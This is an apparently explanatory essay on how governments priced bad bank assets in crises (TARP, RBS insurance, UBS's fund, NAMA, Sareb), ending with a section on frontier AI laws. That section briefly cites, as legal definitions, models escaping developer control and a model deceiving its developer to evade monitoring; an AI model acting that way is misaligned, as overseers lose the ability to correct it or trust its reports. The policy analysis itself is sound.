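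Sellers can still profit from mistakes in the reference prices, but they gain less. Suppose a security with a reference price of 60 may be worth anything from 48 to 72. If the Treasury pays 54, only holders of securities worth less than 54 sell. Those securities are worth 51 on average, so the Treasury overpays by 3, or about 6% of the price. In the auction without reference prices, it overpaid by half.

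Ausubel and Cramton proposed further safeguards for these pools. The Treasury could require sellers to commit to a fixed bundle of securities before seeing the reference prices, so that they could not pick the ones with generous estimates. It could also require them to repay any loss it made, with warrants (rights to buy a company's shares at a set price) or senior debt as security. Warrants in the selling bank are poor security because they are worth least when the bank is doing badly, which is when the securities it sold are likely to have done badly too.

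The evidence that reference prices work comes from laboratory experiments, and the Treasury never tried the design on real banks. *A Procurement Auction for Toxic Assets with Asymmetric Information* (2013) reports experiments in which a simple version avoided serious adverse selection even when the reference prices were inaccurate. In *Endogenous reference price auctions for a diverse set of commodities*, Armantier and Holt (2023) tested a version that derives the reference prices from the auction itself.

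### Why the Treasury bought bank shares

According to Swagel (2009), an economist at the Treasury during the crisis, the auctions were essentially ready by late October 2008. But the Treasury would have held the first one in early December and bought perhaps a few hundred million dollars of securities, then $5 billion to $10 billion a month in later auctions. Officials thought the programme needed at least $200 billion to make a difference. Buying that much would have taken 20 to 40 months.

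Buying shares also does more for a weak bank. If the Treasury pays 10 for a security that the bank carries at 10, the bank swaps one asset for another and its capital stays the same. Putting the same 10 into the bank's shares raises its capital by 10.

Congress had made the auctions harder by requiring the Treasury to take warrants in every company that sold to it. A bid then covered both a security and a stake in the seller. A security worth $10 would sell for $12 if the warrants were worth $2. But two banks' warrants are rarely worth the same, so the Treasury could not easily compare their bids for identical securities.

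Some officials also feared that low auction prices would make other holders of the same securities look insolvent. Swagel thought the Treasury could deal with this by buying a larger share of each security, which would push the price up. That would probably have worked, but the Treasury would still have been influencing the price through the quantity it chose to buy.

On 13 October the heads of the nine largest banks agreed to take government capital, and on 26 October the Treasury decided to cancel the auctions. It bought preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend before ordinary shareholders receive anything, and also received warrants. The dividend was 5% a year for five years and 9% after that. The Treasury could not legally force a healthy bank to take capital, so it offered terms attractive enough for strong banks to accept. Every bank in the main programme got the same terms.

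Congress had created a panel to monitor the spending, and the panel hired a valuation firm to estimate what the shares and warrants were worth when the Treasury announced each purchase. The Congressional Oversight Panel's *Valuing Treasury's Acquisitions* (2009) gives these figures, among others:

| Company | Treasury paid ($bn) | Estimated value ($bn) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Bancorp | 6.6 | 6.3 | 5% |
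| Wells Fargo | 25.0 | 23.2 | 7% |
| JPMorgan Chase | 25.0 | 20.6 | 18% |
| Citigroup, October | 25.0 | 15.5 | 38% |
| Morgan Stanley | 10.0 | 5.8 | 42% |
| Citigroup, November | 20.0 | 10.0 | 50% |
| AIG (an insurer) | 40.0 | 14.8 | 63% |
| All purchases in 2008 | 254.2 | 176.2 | 31% |

The Treasury had avoided valuing each bank, which cost it more when the bank was weaker. AIG and the second Citigroup purchase account for about 45% of the $78 billion shortfall, because the Treasury used terms close to those it had designed for healthy banks. The panel thought the Treasury might not have wanted to reveal which banks it considered weak.

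The total is a rough estimate, because the valuers used only public information and the panel applied the average shortfall of 22% from the eight big banks in the main programme to 311 smaller purchases. But private investors who bought into two of the same banks at about that time got more for their money. Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, got $110 of value for every $100 it put into Goldman Sachs, where the Treasury got $75. Mitsubishi got $91 per $100 from Morgan Stanley, where the Treasury got $58. The panel's advisers cautioned that the deals were not directly comparable, but Swagel agrees that the Treasury paid more than Buffett, and says it did so to get banks to join quickly.

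### Why some overpayment is unavoidable

Economic theory suggests that the Treasury would have struggled to avoid a loss with the auctions too. Jean Tirole's *Overcoming Adverse Selection* (2012) works out the cheapest way for a government to reopen a market that has closed because buyers cannot tell good assets from bad ones. The example here uses simpler numbers than his model.

Many banks each hold one old loan. The loans' values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and only the bank holding a loan knows its value. Each bank could make a profit of 20 on new lending, but it needs 30 in cash, which it can get only by selling the old loan. A bank will therefore accept up to 20 less than its loan is worth, as long as it receives at least 30.

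1. At a price of 30, banks with loans worth up to 50 sell. Those loans average 25, so a private buyer would lose 5 on each. At 40, the buyer would lose 10. Nobody buys, and no bank makes new loans.
2. The government offers 30 and buys the loans worth less than 10. They average 5, so it loses 25 on each.
3. Private buyers know that the worst loans have gone. At 30, they now get loans worth between 10 and 50, which average 30, so they break even and the market reopens.
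4. Half of the banks have now sold their loans and can lend again. This earns an average of 10 per bank, counting all the banks, and the government has lost an average of 2.5.

The government cannot save money by offering the worst banks less than 30. At a lower price, those banks would not have enough cash to lend, and they would do better to sell in the reopened market, which would lower the average quality of loans there again. At equal prices a bank does not care who buys its loan, so the example assumes that the worst loans go to the government. Tirole's own scheme combines outright purchases with deals in which the bank keeps a stake.

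Some overpayment is unavoidable because half of the banks receive 30 for loans worth 25 on average. The government has to bear the difference because private buyers won't. If it bought all of these loans itself, it would lose the same 2.5 per bank and have five times as many loans to manage. If it could break even on an offer, a private buyer could have made the same one, and the market would not have closed.

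The government could reopen the whole market by offering 80, which would persuade every bank to sell. But the loans would be worth 50 on average, so it would lose 30 per bank. That is twelve times as much, for twice the new lending. Tirole concludes that the government should remove just enough bad assets for the market to recover.

Swagel, who had publicly defended the auctions in 2008, denied that the Treasury had to overpay for them to work. He argued that news of the plan had already raised the price of the securities, so the Treasury could pay the new price and still leave banks better off than before. This is right if prices were low because buyers were frightened or short of cash, but it fails to the extent that prices were low because sellers knew more than buyers. Both causes probably lowered prices in 2008, and Swagel writes that the auctions could reduce adverse selection but not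 eliminate it.

Thomas Philippon and Vasiliki Skreta (2012), in *Optimal Interventions in Markets with Adverse Selection*, added that investors learn about a bank from whether it accepts help. If mostly weak banks accept, investors conclude that the others are stronger and give them better terms. This makes staying out more attractive, so the government has to offer more to the banks it wants to bring in. The same happens in step 3 of the example, where the price in the reopened market sets the least that the government can pay.

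They also compared forms of help and found that the cheapest is to lend to banks or guarantee their new borrowing. A second example shows why. Half of the banks hold an old loan worth 100 and the other half one worth 5. Every bank needs 30 for new lending that would earn it 20, and anyone who provides the money can collect only from the old loan. A private lender would have to charge 55 to break even, which costs a strong bank 25 for a profit of 20, so strong banks refuse and the market closes. The government has three ways to bring them in:

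| What the government does | Strong bank gives up | Weak bank gives up | Government's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lends 30 and asks for 50 back | 50 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Pays 30 for half of the old loan | 50 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| Pays 80 for the whole old loan | 100 | 5 | 27.5 |

In each case the strong bank gives up 20 more than it receives, the largest loss it will accept. Lending costs the government least because it pays out no more than the bank needs and has a claim on everything the weak bank owns. Buying the whole loan costs most because the government pays a weak bank the same price that attracts a strong one.

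Even the cheapest form of help can be expensive in total. The US government also guaranteed new bank debt in October 2008. Swagel cites a study by Veronesi and Zingales in which most of the benefit to investors came from those guarantees.

The British and Swiss schemes dealt with old assets, unlike the loans or guarantees that Philippon and Skreta recommend, but they had a similar effect. The bank took the first losses, so moderate errors in its figures cost the state nothing.

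### Britain insured assets that stayed with the bank

By January 2009 the British government had put money into Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and Lloyds, and it feared that both would need more. It considered buying their bad assets, but that would have taken longer and meant taking legal ownership of assets in many countries. Instead it announced the Asset Protection Scheme. A bank would keep its loans and other assets, and the Treasury would insure them against exceptional losses.

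Lloyds raised money from its shareholders and left before signing a final contract, paying £2.5 billion for the support it had received in the meantime. RBS joined in November 2009 with assets of £282 billion. The National Audit Office's *The Asset Protection Scheme* (2010) sets out the terms. RBS bore a first loss of £60 billion, and the Treasury would pay 90% of anything beyond that:

| Total losses (£bn) | RBS bears | Treasury pays |
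|---|---|---|
| 38 | 38 | 0 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 73 | 61.3 | 11.7 |
| 98 | 63.8 | 34.2 |

RBS paid a fee of £700 million a year for three years and £500 million a year after that, with a minimum total of £2.5 billion if it left the scheme. It could stay until 2099, but if it left earlier, it had to repay with interest whatever the Treasury had paid out. For moderate losses, the insurance was therefore closer to a loan.

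The National Audit Office calculated that RBS would have had reason to stay in the scheme until 2099 only if losses exceeded about £73 billion. A rough check gives a similar answer. At 4% interest, a fee of £500 million a year until 2099 is worth about £12 billion today, close to the £11.7 billion that RBS would have had to repay if losses reached £73 billion.

### The first loss was a price in another form

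The Treasury had to decide how large a first loss RBS would bear, though it did not have to value each asset. If it had set that figure below the losses it should have expected, RBS would have had cheap insurance and little reason to chase its debtors, since each extra pound lost would have cost the bank only 10p.

In February 2009, before it had checked the assets, the British Treasury provisionally agreed to a first loss of £42 billion on assets of £325 billion, or 13%. By November it had raised the percentage to 21%. The National Audit Office attributes the change to better knowledge of the assets, an improving economy, a better understanding of the first loss's importance, and concern that the European Commission would reject the original terms. The effects of these reasons can't be separated, but the Treasury clearly checked the assets while it could still change its offer.

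The accounting firms KPMG and Ernst & Young reviewed several million pieces of data on the two banks' assets. RBS had grown by buying other banks and had more than 20 computer systems, and both banks struggled to supply what the Treasury asked for. The British Parliament's Committee of Public Accounts (2011) called this alarming. Where the data were inadequate, the Treasury assumed heavier losses or refused to insure the asset. Banks therefore bore the cost of their own poor records, and the Treasury didn't have to show whether a bank was hiding something or had lost track.

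Even so, the Treasury could not rule out that some of the assets involved fraud or other crimes by third parties. The official responsible for its spending would not approve the scheme without a formal instruction from the chancellor.

Credit Suisse and Citigroup then estimated the losses under four recessions of different severity, and the investment firm BlackRock checked the results with its own models. The Treasury's best estimate was £60 billion, within a range of £50 billion to £76 billion. In a severe recession, it expected losses of £87 billion to £98 billion.

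By 2012 the expected loss had fallen to £38 billion, £22 billion below the earlier estimate, mainly because the economy and asset prices recovered and interest rates stayed very low. If losses had exceeded the estimate by £22 billion, the Treasury would have had to pay almost £20 billion.

### Watching how the bank managed the assets

An insured bank may neglect its bad loans, so the Treasury set up the Asset Protection Agency to supervise RBS. RBS needed the agency's approval for important decisions on the largest assets, and the agency could replace the managers or take over the work itself. Insurance normally ended on a loan's original repayment date, which discouraged RBS from extending loans indefinitely. The contract covered defaults but not sales at a discount, which gave RBS a reason to hold weak loans until they defaulted. To counter this, the agency generally counted the expected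 loss towards the £60 billion when RBS sold a weak loan before it defaulted.

According to the Asset Protection Agency's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2013), its work with RBS on individual assets brought in several hundred million pounds that the bank would not otherwise have recovered. This is the agency's own estimate, and it is small compared with the £22 billion fall in expected losses. As the risk declined, the agency cut the number of data fields RBS had to report from about 150 to 10, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2011-12*.

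RBS left the scheme in October 2012. By then the Treasury had paid out nothing and collected £2.5 billion in fees from each bank, which the agency counted as a profit of £5 billion. The National Audit Office had found in 2010 that the Treasury could have justified a higher minimum fee for RBS, probably towards the top of a range from £1.4 billion to £4.4 billion. The lack of claims does not show whether the fee was right, because insurance can be underpriced even if no one ever claims on it.

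The profit also has the same weakness as Ireland's clawbacks. After putting another £25.5 billion into RBS in 2009, the state held an 84% economic interest in the bank, so as a shareholder it bore about 84% of the first loss. Private shareholders paid only about £0.4 billion of RBS's fee. The first loss still gave the bank's managers a reason to collect what they could, and it kept the insurance from costing the Treasury extra, but it moved little of the risk out of public hands.

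### Switzerland put UBS's money beneath its own

In October 2008 the Swiss National Bank, the country's central bank, agreed to finance a separate fund that would buy assets from UBS, Switzerland's biggest bank, which had lost heavily on securities tied to American mortgages. Mayer Brown's *Summary of Government Interventions in Financial Markets* describes the original plan, in which the central bank would lend up to $54 billion against assets valued at $60 billion. For each asset, the fund would pay the lower of two values as of 30 September, the one in UBS's books and the one the central bank set using independent opinions.

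This rule uses the seller's information without relying on the seller's honesty. If UBS overstated an asset's value, the outside valuation would set the price. If the outside valuation was too high, UBS's figure would set it. A bank short of capital has no reason to carry an asset at less than it thinks the asset is worth. The fund would overpay only if both figures were too high.

The rule gave no protection against a fall in the market after the valuation date, and the fund bought the assets between December 2008 and April 2009. Central Banking's *SNB reveals Stabfund portfolio* reports that the fund bought $38.7 billion of assets, with $3.9 billion of capital from UBS and $34.7 billion from the central bank. Other reports put the central bank's loan at $25.8 billion, probably because some of its exposure required no cash at the start.

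UBS's capital would absorb the first losses, up to about 10% of the price, half the share that RBS bore. Central Banking's *UBS bailout a success so far* put the fund's early loss at $4.6 billion at market prices, $0.7 billion more than UBS had put in. If the fund had been forced to sell then, the central bank would have lost money.

The Swiss fund did not have to sell, and the market recovered. The fund repaid the loan, and in November 2013 UBS bought the fund for $3.76 billion. According to Swissinfo's *UBS buys back StabFund*, the central bank made $5.4 billion, including $1.6 billion of interest. UBS had to buy the fund to get its share of the recovery, whereas Sareb's sellers had no further stake in what they had sold. With the same purchase prices and the same first-loss protection, the central bank would have lost money if the assets had been sold in early 2009, so its profit came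 at least as much from holding them for five years as from the valuation.

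## What the cases have in common

The table sets the cases side by side. It leaves out the United States in 2008, because the Treasury never held its auctions.

| Case | Source of the figures | Who checked them | Basis of the price | What the seller still had at stake | Money recovered from the seller | Result for the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, NAMA | Banks' valuers and records | NAMA's lawyers and valuers | Each loan's estimated long-term value | 5% of the price, in subordinated debt | €334 million | Bonds repaid, return of about 6.8% a year |
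| Spain, Sareb | Banks' books | Auditors, by sample, before the sale; Sareb afterwards | Percentage of book value for each category | Only liability for errors | €339 million in the first year | Loss of about €25 billion |
| Malaysia, Danaharta | New appraisals | Danaharta | 95% of appraised value | 80% of any gain, and no loss on most loans | Possible on only a tenth of the portfolio | Loss of RM1.1 billion |
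| South Korea, KAMCO | Collateral values | KAMCO, after buying | Provisional at first, then fixed percentages | KAMCO could return early loans | $8.5 billion | Profit on the loans, but a $5.7 billion fund deficit |
| Indonesia, IBRA settlements | Unaudited bank data and company forecasts | Partly the original valuers | Value in an economy without a crisis | Little, once IBRA had released the owner | Little | 27% of the debts recovered |
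| China, four AMCs | Banks' books | Nobody | Face value | Nothing | Nothing | 21% collected in cash by 2006 |
| Britain, RBS | RBS | Accountants and outside modellers, before signing | A first loss instead of a price | First £60 billion of losses and 10% of the rest | None needed | No claims, £2.5 billion in fees |
| Switzerland, UBS | UBS and outside valuers | The central bank | The lower of two values | First loss of about 10% | None needed | Gain of $5.4 billion |

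Ireland, Britain and Switzerland left the seller with a share of any loss, and only those three made a profit. The seller's stake doesn't clearly explain the profits, because the Irish banks and UBS recovered their stakes when markets rose. RBS did bear its own losses, but the state owned most of the bank.

### Four studies, four tests of success

*The use of asset management companies in the resolution of banking crises* (Klingebiel, 2000) judged seven agencies against their own objectives. Three were supposed to restructure indebted companies, and only Sweden's managed it. The other four were supposed to sell assets quickly. The American agency and a Spanish one that predates Sareb succeeded, while those in Mexico and the Philippines failed because their governments had given them politically motivated loans or fraudulent assets. Klingebiel concluded that asset management companies suit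 the narrow job of closing failed banks and selling their assets, especially real estate.

The World Bank's 2016 study, *Public Asset Management Companies*, covers nine agencies between 1990 and 2015 and counts an agency as successful if it repaid its bonds with interest. This is a lenient test, because governments also put capital into these agencies and seldom get all of it back. The study counts both Danaharta and Sweden's Securum as successes, although Danaharta returned RM13 billion of its RM14 billion in funding and Securum returned SKr14 billion of SKr24 billion.

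*What Makes a Good 'Bad Bank'?* (Medina Cas and Peresa, 2016), a European Commission paper, compares how quickly NAMA, Sareb and Germany's FMS Wertmanagement sold their assets and whether they helped to repair the banks. By the end of 2015 NAMA had disposed of 75% of its portfolio, FMS 46% and Sareb 15%, but NAMA had been operating for six years and Sareb for only three.

The International Monetary Fund's 2024 note has the largest sample, 30 agencies. Otero-Fernández and colleagues found that only half of the agencies with sufficient data, about a dozen, had repaid their original funding in full. Only five of 17 had recovered more than half of the loans' book value. More than 40% of the agencies were still operating at the end of 2022, so some of these figures may improve. But agencies that publish little are more likely to be left out of the count, and they are probably not the best performers.

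The recovery rate, the most common measure, can be very misleading. The Resolution Trust Corporation, which the United States set up in 1989 to deal with failed savings and loan associations, recovered 87% of the value of its assets, the highest rate in the World Bank's table. But it had taken over whole institutions, including their good loans, and only 20% of its loans were non-performing, according to a 2018 policy brief that shares the study's title, *Public Asset Management Companies*. Closing those institutions still cost some $88 billion more than the assets brought in.

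The size of the haircut is also a poor guide to how accurate the price was, because the same percentage can come from a fresh appraisal or from the seller's own figures. NAMA's haircut was 57%, Sareb's was about 53%, and those of Danaharta and Nigeria's agency, AMCON, were both 54%. For loans backed by property, AMCON paid the average of two valuations that the selling bank supplied, subject to review within a year by an appraiser that AMCON and the bank chose together. It did not disclose its prices.

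### The conditions that the studies name

The World Bank's study lists five preconditions for a public AMC:

- The government is willing to recognise losses and reform the banks.
- The crisis threatens the whole financial system and puts public money at risk.
- Somebody has made a sound diagnosis of the banks, and it shows enough bad assets of a similar kind.
- The country has a tradition of independent and accountable public bodies.
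- The law deals effectively with failing banks, debt recovery and creditors' rights.

The diagnosis matters most for the price. In March 1998 the South Korean government applied international standards to the banks' loans, and the share that counted as bad rose from 5% to 18%. By then KAMCO had been buying bad loans for about four months. In Latvia, where bad loans reached 19% of lending in 2010, a careful diagnosis led the government to do without an AMC, because Scandinavian parent banks owned about 60% of the banking sector and could cover the losses.

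The studies agree that independence matters. Klingebiel blamed political pressure for the failures in Mexico and the Philippines, and the 2018 brief found that Indonesia met none of the preconditions.

The studies disagree about whether agencies should have special legal powers. Thirteen of the 30 agencies in the Monetary Fund's sample had them, such as the right to transfer loans without the borrower's consent. Otero-Fernández and colleagues advise against special powers because they put other creditors at a disadvantage, and would rather governments improved the law for everyone. The World Bank's study accepts them for a limited time and under close oversight. The sources on Ireland conflict, as Medina Cas and Peresa write that NAMA's powers sped up its collections and sales, while the 2018 brief records that NAMA had special powers but did not use them.

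The agreement between the studies is also weaker evidence than it looks. The Monetary Fund's note takes its preconditions partly from the World Bank's study, and Medina Cas and Peresa draw on Klingebiel's work. All the studies looked at a small number of agencies after the event and picked out what the better ones had in common.

The preconditions may be necessary, but they did not protect Spain from paying too much for Sareb's loans. Spain had a systemic crisis, a bank-by-bank diagnosis, a reform programme and foreclosure laws that, if anything, favoured lenders. The World Bank's study even cites Sareb as an example of good practice for using independent experts in its valuation. Ten years later Sareb could not repay €20.6 billion.

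### Why a profit does not prove that the price was right

In the office-block example from the first section, the AMC paid 50 for a loan that brought in 60 after six years, which was 12 too much. But if a state guarantee lets the AMC borrow at 1%, it owes 53 when the money comes in and reports a profit of 7. If it has to borrow at 4%, it owes 63 and reports a loss of 3 on the same loan, bought at the same price.

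FMS is a real and much larger example. In 2010 it took over €175.6 billion of assets from Hypo Real Estate, a failed German lender, at full book value. The European Commission found that this was €16.2 billion more than the assets' long-term economic value. FMS has nevertheless reported profits since 2012, including €413 million before tax in 2015.

German accounting rules did not require it to show its assets at market value. Between 2010 and 2015, the market value of its derivatives, contracts that banks often use to offset changes in interest rates, fell from minus €14.6 billion to minus €34.7 billion. Medina Cas and Peresa call the difference a hidden loss. Gains on the assets that the contracts protected may have offset some of it, so the true loss could be smaller, but the reported profit does not indicate its size.

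New accounting rules moved Sareb's results in the other direction, though they did not change its assets or what it had paid for them. When the Bank of Spain made it value the assets one by one, Sareb had to set aside another €2.04 billion, 90% of it charged to 2014 and 2015, and convert €2.17 billion of subordinated debt into shares.

NAMA estimates that it overpaid the banks by about €10 billion, measured on the day of the transaction, and does not treat its profit as proof of a good price. Of this overpayment, €5.6 billion was state aid built into the price, and about €4.5 billion came from the fall in property values after the valuation date.

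The agencies also had aims other than profit. By May 2016 NAMA had paid for 2,042 social homes, and it planned to fund 20,000 homes by 2020. Sareb intended to provide up to 4,000 social homes for rent.

The purchases were mainly meant to repair the banks. Peiris (2025), a European Central Bank working paper, asks whether the purchases in Ireland, Slovenia and Spain were only a form of capital and liquidity support. It finds that AMCs have a separate advantage because they reduce the costs of loan defaults, including the harm to other banks when one bank's sales push prices down. If that is right, a purchase can be worthwhile even when the agency loses money on it.

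### What Ireland and Spain can show

Ireland and Spain look like a natural experiment. Both had a property crash, paid for bad loans with state-guaranteed bonds, and applied similar haircuts. Ireland's agency valued each loan and made a profit, while Spain's set prices using percentages and lost half of what it had paid. This suggests that valuing loans individually works better.

Judging by the house price figures in Medina Cas and Peresa's paper, the property market was only slightly better for NAMA than for Sareb, though market differences are the usual objection to comparing them. Irish prices fell by about a third between 2009 and 2012, and in 2015 they were still about 14% below their 2009 level. British prices rose by about 31% between 2009 and 2015. A portfolio with two thirds of its value in Ireland and one third in Britain would therefore have been worth roughly the same in 2015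 as in 2009. Spanish prices were about 6% lower in 2015 than in 2012, when Sareb was set up. House prices are a crude measure for offices and building land.

The agencies' assets differed far more. NAMA dealt with about 800 borrowers, who mostly owed large commercial loans that it could sell in big packages to institutional investors. Sareb had far more loans and properties, many of them small, and made most of its money by selling to individual buyers. Because these sales were slow, it paid interest for more years. Some of the gap between the two agencies' results therefore comes from the assets the banks handed over, regardless of how they were priced.

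Spain was the more cautious buyer relative to official estimates. It paid 5% to 10% less than its own estimate of the loans' long-term economic value, while Ireland paid its valuers' full estimate. A further 10% discount would have saved Sareb about €5 billion and some interest, but Sareb lost about €25 billion. Spain's estimate was therefore probably too high for assets that would take so long to sell. We cannot tell how much better individual valuations would have done, because nobody at the time of the sale valued the Spanish loans individually, as Ireland did with its own.

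A valuation is better judged by what a competent outsider would have estimated on the same day than by what the market did next. The cases offer some evidence of that kind, and it supports a few patterns.

### Sellers' errors

Where somebody checked, the sellers' figures usually erred in the sellers' favour. This was true of the property valuations that NAMA replaced (though a few of the new ones were higher than the bank's), the former owners' debts in Indonesia, and the asset lists that Sareb corrected.

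This evidence has its own bias, because people worried about overpaying look hardest at high figures. The pattern also doesn't show that sellers lied, since some had very poor records.

Independent experts made mistakes too, in both directions. The British Treasury's advisers were too pessimistic about RBS, while Indonesia's advisers valued the Dipasena shrimp farm far too highly.

### Checks before payment and claims afterwards

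NAMA reduced property values by replacing valuations it had rejected, and its clawback brought in only about a seventh as much as those reductions. Sareb did most of its checking after it had paid, and got back less than 1% of the price in the first year. In Britain, the Treasury raised RBS's first loss during negotiations, which moved about £24 billion of possible losses on the final portfolio from the Treasury to the bank.

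Later claims ran into other problems. When Indonesian ministers tried to reopen the settlements, many former owners stopped cooperating. In Germany, the Commission knew from the start that the surviving part of Hypo Real Estate could not repay the full €16.2 billion. It approved the aid partly because the state owned the bank and would receive the proceeds of its sale.

The Irish comparison somewhat understates how useful clawbacks can be, though, because careful checking beforehand leaves fewer errors to claim for, and NAMA's clawback covered little beyond faulty legal documents.

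South Korea is the clear counterexample. KAMCO recovered about a quarter of everything it had paid by returning loans to the banks, and it did not have to prove fault. Otero-Fernández and colleagues note a drawback of such rights: an agency that can return a loan has less reason to work on it.

### Speed and accuracy

Agencies that valued loans faster usually did so less accurately. Indonesia and Spain set their values within one to three months, while Ireland took more than two years and got the most detailed picture of its banks' losses.

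NAMA, the Irish agency, took its time but still overpaid. It used property values from November 2009 while the market fell, which accounts for €4.5 billion of the overpayment it estimated. That is nearly twice what it saved by checking the valuations. Delay did not cause all of this loss, since some of the fall came after NAMA had paid, but a more recent valuation date would have avoided part of it.

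Advice on timing conflicts. Otero-Fernández and colleagues would wait until the first panic has passed, because loans are hardest to price during it. But according to the World Bank's study, losses grow while governments wait. The Czech Republic and Slovakia took about a decade in the 1990s to design effective programmes, and meanwhile people stripped assets from the indebted companies.

Some agencies avoided the choice by paying quickly and settling the price later, as Ireland did with interim prices and South Korea with provisional ones. Switzerland moved quickly without reopening the price. Its fund began buying from UBS about two months after the announcement and limited the risk of overpaying by paying the lower of two values.

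## What AI regulators learn from developers

Every AMC in the earlier cases received a list of the loans it was taking over. The list could be wrong, as Sareb found, but the agency knew the loans existed and could send someone to inspect the buildings. Regulators of frontier AI often have no comparable list of models. Some of the most capable models run only inside the companies that built them, and whether a law applies to a model can depend on a number that only its developer knows.

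As of December 2026, the main laws on frontier AI are California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. All three require developers to describe how they manage the risk of serious harm and to publish or submit parts of that description. The US federal government relies on voluntary commitments, and Congress has not passed any of the bills that would go further.

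### What California requires

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. A frontier model, for the purposes of this law, is a general AI model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A company that has started training such a model is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has four main duties:

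- It publishes a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, follows that framework, and reviews it at least once a year.
- With each new frontier model that it releases, it publishes a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played.
- It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. This is due every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the company itself specifies.
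- It reports a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

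The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a loss of control over a model only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An AI agent could break into another company's computers and do modest damage without meeting any of these conditions.

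### Who checks the documents

A bank's template for NAMA had about 350 items, whereas SB 53 lists topics and lets the developer decide how much to write about each. According to staff of the California State Assembly (2025), legislators removed several provisions from the bill to meet opponents' objections, including a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Assembly staff noted in another analysis that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures.

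GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify it. The law gives those bodies few ways to do so. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act provides an independent way to verify developers' claims. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to test a model or demand the data behind a summary. Developers may also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages from what they publish. They must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years, but the law has no procedure for the state to request it.

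California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include missing documents, unreported incidents, breaches of the company's own framework, and materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law excuses a false statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. The Irish banks that could not add up their own loans might have met the first condition, but perhaps not the second. The fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

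California has since passed two laws on AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). The governor ordered a review of the rules in September 2026, and the results came out in November. The governor's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists the main recommendations: safety standards set by the state, mandatory outside testing throughout a model's development, and a power to order an emergency shutdown. Most of these proposals would need new legislation.

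### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It has the same thresholds as SB 53 and requires the same quarterly summaries. Its main addition is a register of large developers, who must file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York and renew it every two years. The act lacks SB 53's protection for employees who report dangers to the authorities.

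CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison, also covers Illinois, whose law requires outside evaluation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that Illinois has enacted the law. Legislators in California and New York had considered such a rule and dropped it.

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. A model that took more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Most of the detail on how to do this is in a code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily. The code's safety chapter requires a report on each model when the company puts it on the market. Signatories must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find qualified people. Companies that don't sign must meet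 the Act's duties another way.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25, or designation by the Commission |
| Yearly revenue for the full duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No minimum |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
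| Outside evaluation | Optional, but the developer must disclose its extent | Optional, but the developer must disclose its extent | Required by the code, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and restrict its sale in the EU. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently gives it misleading information or refuses it access to a model, whereas California would excuse a careless mistake if it was reasonable. The Commission's right to run its own evaluation is the power in these laws closest to NAMA's right to reject a bank's valuation and order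 another.

### The Accord and the federal bills

The US government has mostly obtained information from AI developers by agreement. By June 2026, according to CSIS, a federal testing centre had arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models before release, and an executive order that month set up a voluntary scheme for early access.

Companies went further on 29 September, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The Accord is not a law and carries no statutory penalty.

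Members of Congress have put forward three larger proposals, which the news site Transformer compared in December 2026. None of them is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. They differ in how much the regulator would see:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards.
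- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, so far only a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do.

The SAFE AI Act draft would do the most to reduce developers' information advantage, because government staff would see both the tests and the developers' accounts of them. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

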